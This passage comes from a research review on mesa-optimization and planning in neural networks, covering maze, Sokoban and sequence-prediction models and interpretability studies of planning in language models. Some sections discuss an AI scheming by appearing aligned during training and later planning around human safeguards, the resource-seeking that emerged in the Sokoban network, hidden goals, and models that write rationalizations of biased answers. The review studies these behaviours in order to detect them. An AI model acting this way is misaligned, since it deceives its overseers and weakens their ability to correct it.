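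where w(u, v) is the length of the link between them. Here path length is clearly the criterion for comparing routes, which it isn't in the Sokoban network. But the researchers chose a design that takes the minimum over each point's neighbours, so training only had to find the right thing to minimize. As with the chess programs whose tree search is hard-coded, part of the optimization was there before training began.

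### Optimizing a prediction

von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, apply the term "mesa-optimizer" to systems with no path to find and nowhere to go. They trained transformers to predict the next item in sequences of numbers or vectors. Each sequence follows its own rule, so the transformer has to learn the rule from the items it has already seen, without changing its parameters.

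They propose that the transformer does this by running gradient descent inside itself. It builds a small temporary model, Φ, that predicts each item from the one before, and adjusts Φ to reduce

L(Φ) = ½ × the sum of (next item − Φ × current item)², over the items seen so far

Suppose the sequence so far is 1, 2, 4. Starting from Φ = 0, three gradient steps of size 0.1 raise Φ to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75. The prediction for the next item, 4Φ, rises from 0 to 4, then 6, then 7, and approaches 8 with more steps.

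von Oswald and colleagues prove that a single simplified attention layer can take one such step, if its weights are right and each position in the input also contains the item before it. Stacking these layers doesn't give ordinary gradient descent, but they describe another arrangement of many layers that reaches the best Φ. They then looked for signs of the method in trained transformers. As their theory predicted, the first layer copies the previous item into the current position, so that later layers can use the pair. From this and other tests, they conclude that ordinary training on prediction produced the internal optimizer.

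If this is right, the transformer fits the 2019 definition rather well. The values of Φ are a search space, the squared error is an objective, and the procedure is gradient descent, which Hubinger and colleagues count as optimization. The transformer never calculates the squared error, only the step that reduces it. But a small enough step reduces the error for any sequence, whereas dead-end filling produces paths only on trees.

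Taufeeque and colleagues reply that fitting a regression "doesn't constitute agentic behavior", so they present their own network as the first agentic example. They are right that the two differ, since the transformer optimizes its prediction but takes no steps to change the sequence. If the worry is that a system will plan its way to the wrong outcome, the Sokoban player is the better example. However, the 2019 definition doesn't mention agency, so the transformer's lack of it doesn't rule it out as a mesa-optimizer.

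The transformer also lacks the kind of goal family that the maze network has. A different sequence gives it different data to fit, but the goal is always to predict the next item. A user can make it learn many rules but can't make it use them for anything else.

| System | What it searches | How it compares candidates | Which goals a user can set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze network | Sets of open cells, on a generous reading | It closes dead ends without comparing routes | Which two cells to join |
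| Sokoban network of Taufeeque and colleagues | Pieces of path for the boxes and the agent | The strongest direction suppresses the others, and the first path to connect tends to win | Where the targets are, in any layout |
| Path-merging transformer of Saparov and colleagues | Points that can be reached from each point | By whether the goal is among them | The start and a goal that can be reached from it |
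| Spectral transformer of Cohen and colleagues | The links available at each step | By estimated closeness to the target | Any two points in a small connected graph |
| Graph network of He and colleagues | Ways to reach each point through its neighbours | By path length, using a built-in minimum | The starting point |
| Sequence transformer of von Oswald and colleagues | Settings of a small predictive model | By following the gradient of the squared error | None, since it always predicts the next item |

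## Whether narrow examples help in studying more capable mesa-optimizers

In his post, Garriga-Alonso doubted that researchers could learn much about more capable mesa-optimizers from the maze network, because it can optimize for so few goals. On AXRP, he complained that the network has a small state space and that its procedure works for only one problem.

He also thought that mazes are too forgiving, much more so than Sokoban. Mini and colleagues' agent, which looks for cheese in mazes, can head up and to the right, then correct itself if that turns out slightly wrong. Training therefore doesn't select very strongly for long-term planning, and any planning that develops may use less machinery and generalize less.

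### Few goals or an easy search

The number of goals a system can pursue is separate from how much it has to search. A chess program has one goal but must search extensively to achieve it, while a table of the best routes between every pair of towns in a country serves an enormous number of goals without searching. The reason in Garriga-Alonso's post is about goals, but the reasons in his interview are mostly about how little search a maze requires.

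The Sokoban network differs from the maze network much more in its search than in its goals, since a user can still only choose where the boxes should end up. Garriga-Alonso and his collaborators nevertheless recommended it as a model organism, which suggests that a limited range of goals is not the main reason the maze network is unhelpful.

In the interview, he even treated having a single goal as an advantage. He suspects that most trained networks are not coherent agents with one aim, and that they contain simpler tendencies, such as a tendency to go right. But training selected the Sokoban network strongly for solving levels, which takes planning, so he expected to find planning in it. A researcher who knows what goal a network should have also knows what to look for. He therefore seems to blame the wrong thing in his post, at least for someone who wants to see how a network plans.

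An experiment could separate the effects of the range of goals and the difficulty of the search. Some networks could solve the usual acyclic mazes but accept more kinds of request, such as visiting several cells in a given order. Others could keep the two marks but face doors that lock behind the agent. If only the networks with locking doors learned to compare alternatives, that would suggest that the difficulty of the search matters more. Nobody seems to have run this comparison.

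### What small mazes make possible

*Understanding mesa optimization using toy models* presents mazes as a good starting point. It studies small transformers trained to write out the shortest path through a maze, which is described in text as a list of connected positions with a start and an end. People have studied mazes and their solutions thoroughly, so it is easier to say what a search would look like inside a maze solver than inside a large language model. Studying small transformers also takes far fewer resources.

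Researchers can also examine a small network more completely than a large one. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that their analysis of the Sokoban network's weights applies to every input, whereas recent explanations of a large language model's behaviour hold only for the prompts that researchers examined.

Mazes also make it easy to change one thing at a time. The toy-models team planned to test their transformers on larger mazes, mazes with loops, open fields without walls, and mazes generated by other programs. They expected that a model that had learned to search would handle these changes better than one that relied on memorized patterns.

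Nothing prevents these transformers from outputting a path through a wall. They learn to avoid walls only because the paths in their training data never cross one. The team compared this to how language models learn grammar and human values from examples of good behaviour, without anyone enforcing either. In a maze, researchers can find out exactly which changes make a model start producing paths through walls.

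The team hoped eventually to find and change a model's representation of its goal. When a reader complained that the post was vague about how a model could acquire the wrong objective, a team member gave the example of a model that might learn to go to the top right of a maze because the end was usually there in training.

A later commenter predicted that models would learn to find *a* path more reliably than the shortest path. A model can learn that only the shortest path is correct if its training mazes also contain longer valid paths, and if those paths don't share another feature that the model could more easily learn to avoid. IT-Net's results fit this prediction, because its training mazes had no loops and it sometimes returned a valid route that was longer than necessary.

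These are good reasons to study mazes, but most of them depend on the researcher already knowing what the goal is, where it appears in the input, and what a correct plan looks like. In a more capable system, these may be what researchers want to discover.

### Misgeneralization without a mesa-optimizer

People have also discussed running a practical experiment based on Matthew Barnett's maze of keys and chests, where an agent might keep collecting useless keys. Vladimir Mikulik, one of the 2019 paper's co-authors, thought this was one of the best proposals so far for demonstrating misaligned mesa-optimization. But he wasn't sure the behaviour would be enough evidence of mesa-optimization if the agent's policy was very simple. He pointed out that an inner alignment failure isn't necessarily an example of a mesa-optimizer.

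The reply was that researchers could compare the trained agent with two hand-written programs, one designed to collect keys and the other to open chests, each as well as possible. This would show which aim the agent's behaviour serves, but not how the agent chooses its moves, so it doesn't remove Mikulik's doubt. Another commenter said the danger comes from capabilities that generalize when the objective doesn't, and asked why mesa-optimization in particular should matter. Mikulik answered that he hadn't meant to suggest that mesa-optimization mattered in particular, and that a demonstration of inner alignment failure would be exciting enough.

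DT-Net's mistakes on mazes with loops are useful in the same way. Someone who looked at the training mazes could have predicted these mistakes by listing simple rules that fit the data ("draw the shortest path", "draw any path", "remove the dead ends") and finding a maze where the rules give different answers. This method should work for other narrow tasks. It is much harder to apply to a language model, because nobody can list all the simple aims that would fit its training data.

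### Picking the best of many options

Garriga-Alonso had hoped to detect planning in a network without having to understand most of what the network was doing. He originally expected a planner to score possible futures and act on the best one. Researchers could then search the activations for a set of scores and a step that determined the action by picking the best score, even if they never worked out how the network represented the futures or why it scored them as it did.

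He imagined that researchers might find thousands of instances in one network and catalogue them. They might then be able to tell when the network predicted a large reward, or set the numbers to zero to stop it from pursuing long-term goals. He also thought that even a very intelligent system would have difficulty hiding the pattern, because it would have to change its own internal structure.

Filan objected that scoring options doesn't make a goal long-term. Someone who just likes waving his left arm could add 1,000 to the score of every action that involves waving it, then pick the action with the highest score. Garriga-Alonso replied that short-term goals would probably become something like cached skills, which a network can use without predicting outcomes. He hoped that fewer short-term goals would then appear in the search, and that researchers could trace the scores back to what produced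 them.

This reply doesn't seem strong enough to rescue the method. A short-term choice can still involve comparing options, as when the Sokoban network chooses between two routes for a box. The pattern also appears in every language model, whatever it is doing, because the model ends each step by scoring every possible next word. A detector would have to exclude these scores and many others like them.

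The Sokoban network acts on a plan, but researchers haven't found it scoring complete plans, so a detector for scored plans might find nothing. One small network like this can refute the claim that planning always looks a certain way, though it can't show what planning looks like in larger systems.

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) reports finding roughly the right kind of numbers in language models. The activations of a few "value neurons" predict the expected value of the model's current state, so they can indicate how confident the model is before it starts writing an answer. The activations of a few "dopamine neurons" predict the error in that expectation at each step of reasoning, which is roughly how much better or worse things are going than expected. But a score for the current state is not enough for Garriga-Alonso's pattern, which requires scores for several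 alternatives and a step that chooses between them.

### How much planning scheming takes

Garriga-Alonso wanted to detect *scheming*, by which he meant an AI pursuing its own goals in ways its developers or users would not approve of if they knew why. He had assumed that scheming would require careful predictions about the future, but conversations at the workshop where Filan interviewed him made him less sure. An AI might only need to reason that people won't let it do what it wants if it seems misaligned, so it should do whatever seems aligned at the moment. This takes very little planning, so the mechanism he hoped to detect might not be there.

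Filan suggested that an AI doesn't need to think very hard to play along during training, but might need to plan a lot to get around human safeguards afterward. Garriga-Alonso agreed that complicated safeguards could make planning necessary. He concluded that his original idea of what planning looks like was wrong, but not that studying planning was useless. That seems reasonable, but it means a detector for elaborate planning might give no warning while an AI was just playing along, which is when its developers could most easily retrain it.

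He was most worried about long-term goals, because they give an AI a reason to acquire resources. This doesn't apply to the maze network, which only draws a picture. The Sokoban network comes a little closer, because it learned to give itself more time to think, which Filan observed is a resource. He knew of no earlier case in which reinforcement learning had taught a network to do this.

The network's pacing, which loses it some reward but gives it time to plan, shows that training can produce resource-seeking that nobody asked for, simply because the resource is useful. But the network can't save up thinking time for the next level, and it has no one to hide the pacing from. To study longer-term aims in a small system, researchers could let an agent carry what it gains in one level over to later ones, without having to widen its range of goals.

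### Planning in language models

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model from Anthropic, sometimes chooses a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it, even though it writes one word at a time.

They built a second model that approximates Haiku's internal activity with 30 million *features*, many of which stand for recognizable concepts. They traced how these features affected one another on a given prompt, formed a hypothesis, and tested it by changing the corresponding activity in Haiku itself.

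In their main example, the first line of a couplet ended in "grab it", and Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku began the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed words in the middle of the line to suit "habit". Suppressing both words and adding a feature for "green" affected the last word only if the researchers did it at the line break. When they added features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, the line ended in the added word 70% of the time.

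This is good evidence that Haiku had a plan and acted on it. It even had two candidates, which is part of what a search requires. There is less evidence that it evaluated them. Some of the added words ruined the rhyme. After a line ending in "light", for example, Haiku wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." The need for a rhyme apparently helped to select the candidates, but Haiku didn't reject a plan that failed to rhyme. (The edit may also have been strong enough to override a check that normally works.)

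Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tools missed some or because Haiku doesn't always plan. Their methods gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes and describe them as existence proofs.

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani and Watts (2025) found that Gemma-2-2B, a smaller model, improvised on the poem task where Haiku planned. When it wrote code, it switched between planning and improvising on similar problems, and sometimes from one token to the next.

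Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, proposed a stricter definition of planning. A model must have an internal representation of a future word or idea that causes it both to produce that word or idea later (*forward planning*) and to write something that leads up to it (*backward planning*). For example, a model that completes "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant" has to choose "an" because "accountant" comes next.

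Researchers tested five models from the Qwen-3 family, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Only the largest model reliably chose "an" when it was correct, and the smallest always chose "a". Strengthening the features for the planned word made the models much more likely to choose "an" in cases where they had failed, but strengthening random features did not.

The results for couplets were weaker. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the largest model produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This is a fairly large effect, since the model normally rhymes only about 60% of the time. But it was just as likely to produce the new rhyme when they gave it the wording of its original second line, so it had planned the rhyme but did little to fit the rest of the line to it.

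Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried to reproduce the importance of the line break in four open models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. The results for Gemma 2 2B show what went wrong:

| Change at the line break | What Jacopin counted | With the change | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a new word's feature and suppress the natural rhyme | Lines that begin with the new word | 703 of 720 | 0 of 720 |
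| The same | Lines that end in the new word's rhyme | 38 of 720 | 21 of 720 |
| Copy in the internal state from a poem with another rhyme | Lines that end in the other poem's rhyme | 11 of 1,260 | 4 of 1,260 |

Adding the feature nearly always changed the next word, but its effect had disappeared by the end of the line. The increase from 21 to 38 is misleading, because a line that begins with the new word may also repeat it at the end. Jacopin's strictest count, which excludes lines containing the new word, fell from 20 to zero.

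Jacopin calls this result a boundary condition, not a refutation. The models were much smaller than Haiku, and the features were found with a different method. That method looks for features that promote a given word, so it could miss a more abstract plan. Copying the whole internal state avoids this problem, but Jacopin could run that test on only one model.

The most discouraging result for narrow examples may be that one model can plan in several unrelated ways. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 models use different mechanisms to choose between "a" and "an" and to write couplets, and they describe the models' planning abilities as piecemeal. If they are right, fully understanding one planning mechanism might not help researchers find the others in the same model, let alone in a different one. However, the mechanisms often shared a pattern, in which features for the planned word activate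 other features that prepare for it. This pattern is general enough that it might carry over to other models even if the details don't.

Language models may plan so little because of how they are trained. In ordinary training on text, the model always receives the correct preceding words, whatever it would have written itself, so its bad planning never affects the text it has to continue. In reinforcement learning, the model continues from its own outputs, so bad planning affects what follows. The Sokoban network was trained by reinforcement learning, so it may be a better guide to language models trained that way than to those trained only on text.

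Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, also found that how far ahead a language model plans depends on the task. The models they studied kept information about correct continuations that went unused. A search needs alternatives like these, but a model can store alternatives without comparing them.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) returns to a setting more like a maze, in which GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model, navigates a grid. Using probes, the researchers found information about the locations of the agent and the goal in the model's internal states. Before the model wrote out its reasoning, these states also contained information about longer-range plans. Afterwards, they focused more narrowly on the next action.

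This suggests that a language model can have some of the same components as a small planner, but the evidence comes only from probes. According to *Where's the Plan?* (2026), a probe can find representations that are compatible with planning, but researchers can identify where a plan affects the output only by replacing the model's internal activity.

In 2025 Taufeeque and colleagues wrote that modern AI agents appear to reason, but that it is unresolved whether they internally optimize a goal. The later studies show that some language models represent a future word and act on it, and that one represents its position, its goal and a plan on a grid. They don't show a model comparing possible outcomes by a criterion of its own that it keeps across tasks, so they don't resolve the question.

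### Goals in words

A user gives the maze network its goal by colouring two squares, so anyone searching the network for that goal knows what to look for. A language model receives its goals in words, often several at once and some only implied. Finding a representation of the user's request would be useful, but someone worried about scheming wants to know whether the model also has an aim that stays the same when the request changes.

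The maze network can't provide much practice at this, because nobody has found such an aim in it. The cheese-seeking agent is better, since it sometimes heads for the top-right corner when the cheese is elsewhere. Researchers could also train small agents to follow instructions while keeping a preference that the instructions don't mention, and then see which methods reveal it. These agents could be very narrow and still be useful, as long as they had both kinds of goal.

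Even so, hidden goals may be harder to find in language models. Lindsey and colleagues could start from the word "rabbit" and trace its causes back to the line break, but Hanna and Ameisen point out that a hidden goal might affect a model's behaviour without producing any one word that reveals it. They suggest tracing the causes of broader actions, such as refusing a request, but researchers would first have to find the pattern of internal activity that corresponds to the action.

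Reading what the model writes may not be enough either. *What's the plan?* (2026) cites earlier findings that when researchers bias language models towards a wrong answer, the models often write reasoning that rationalizes it. The model must already have been considering that answer when it began to write, so its stated reasons don't reliably show how it reached its conclusion.

Methods for studying small networks seem to carry over to more capable systems better than findings about those networks do. Researchers have edited internal activity to redirect the cheese-seeking agent, the Sokoban network, robots and Haiku, although these systems work very differently. Small networks are also useful for testing new methods, because researchers can check the results against what they already know. For example, a method for detecting search should distinguish breadth-first search from a sorting routine.

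A method that passes such tests may still fail on the systems people are most worried about. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of this kind of research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say it is unclear whether current methods are suitable or sufficient for crucial failures that behavioural tests don't catch well. But if a method can't find the plan in the small Sokoban network, there is little reason to trust it when it finds no plan in a language model.
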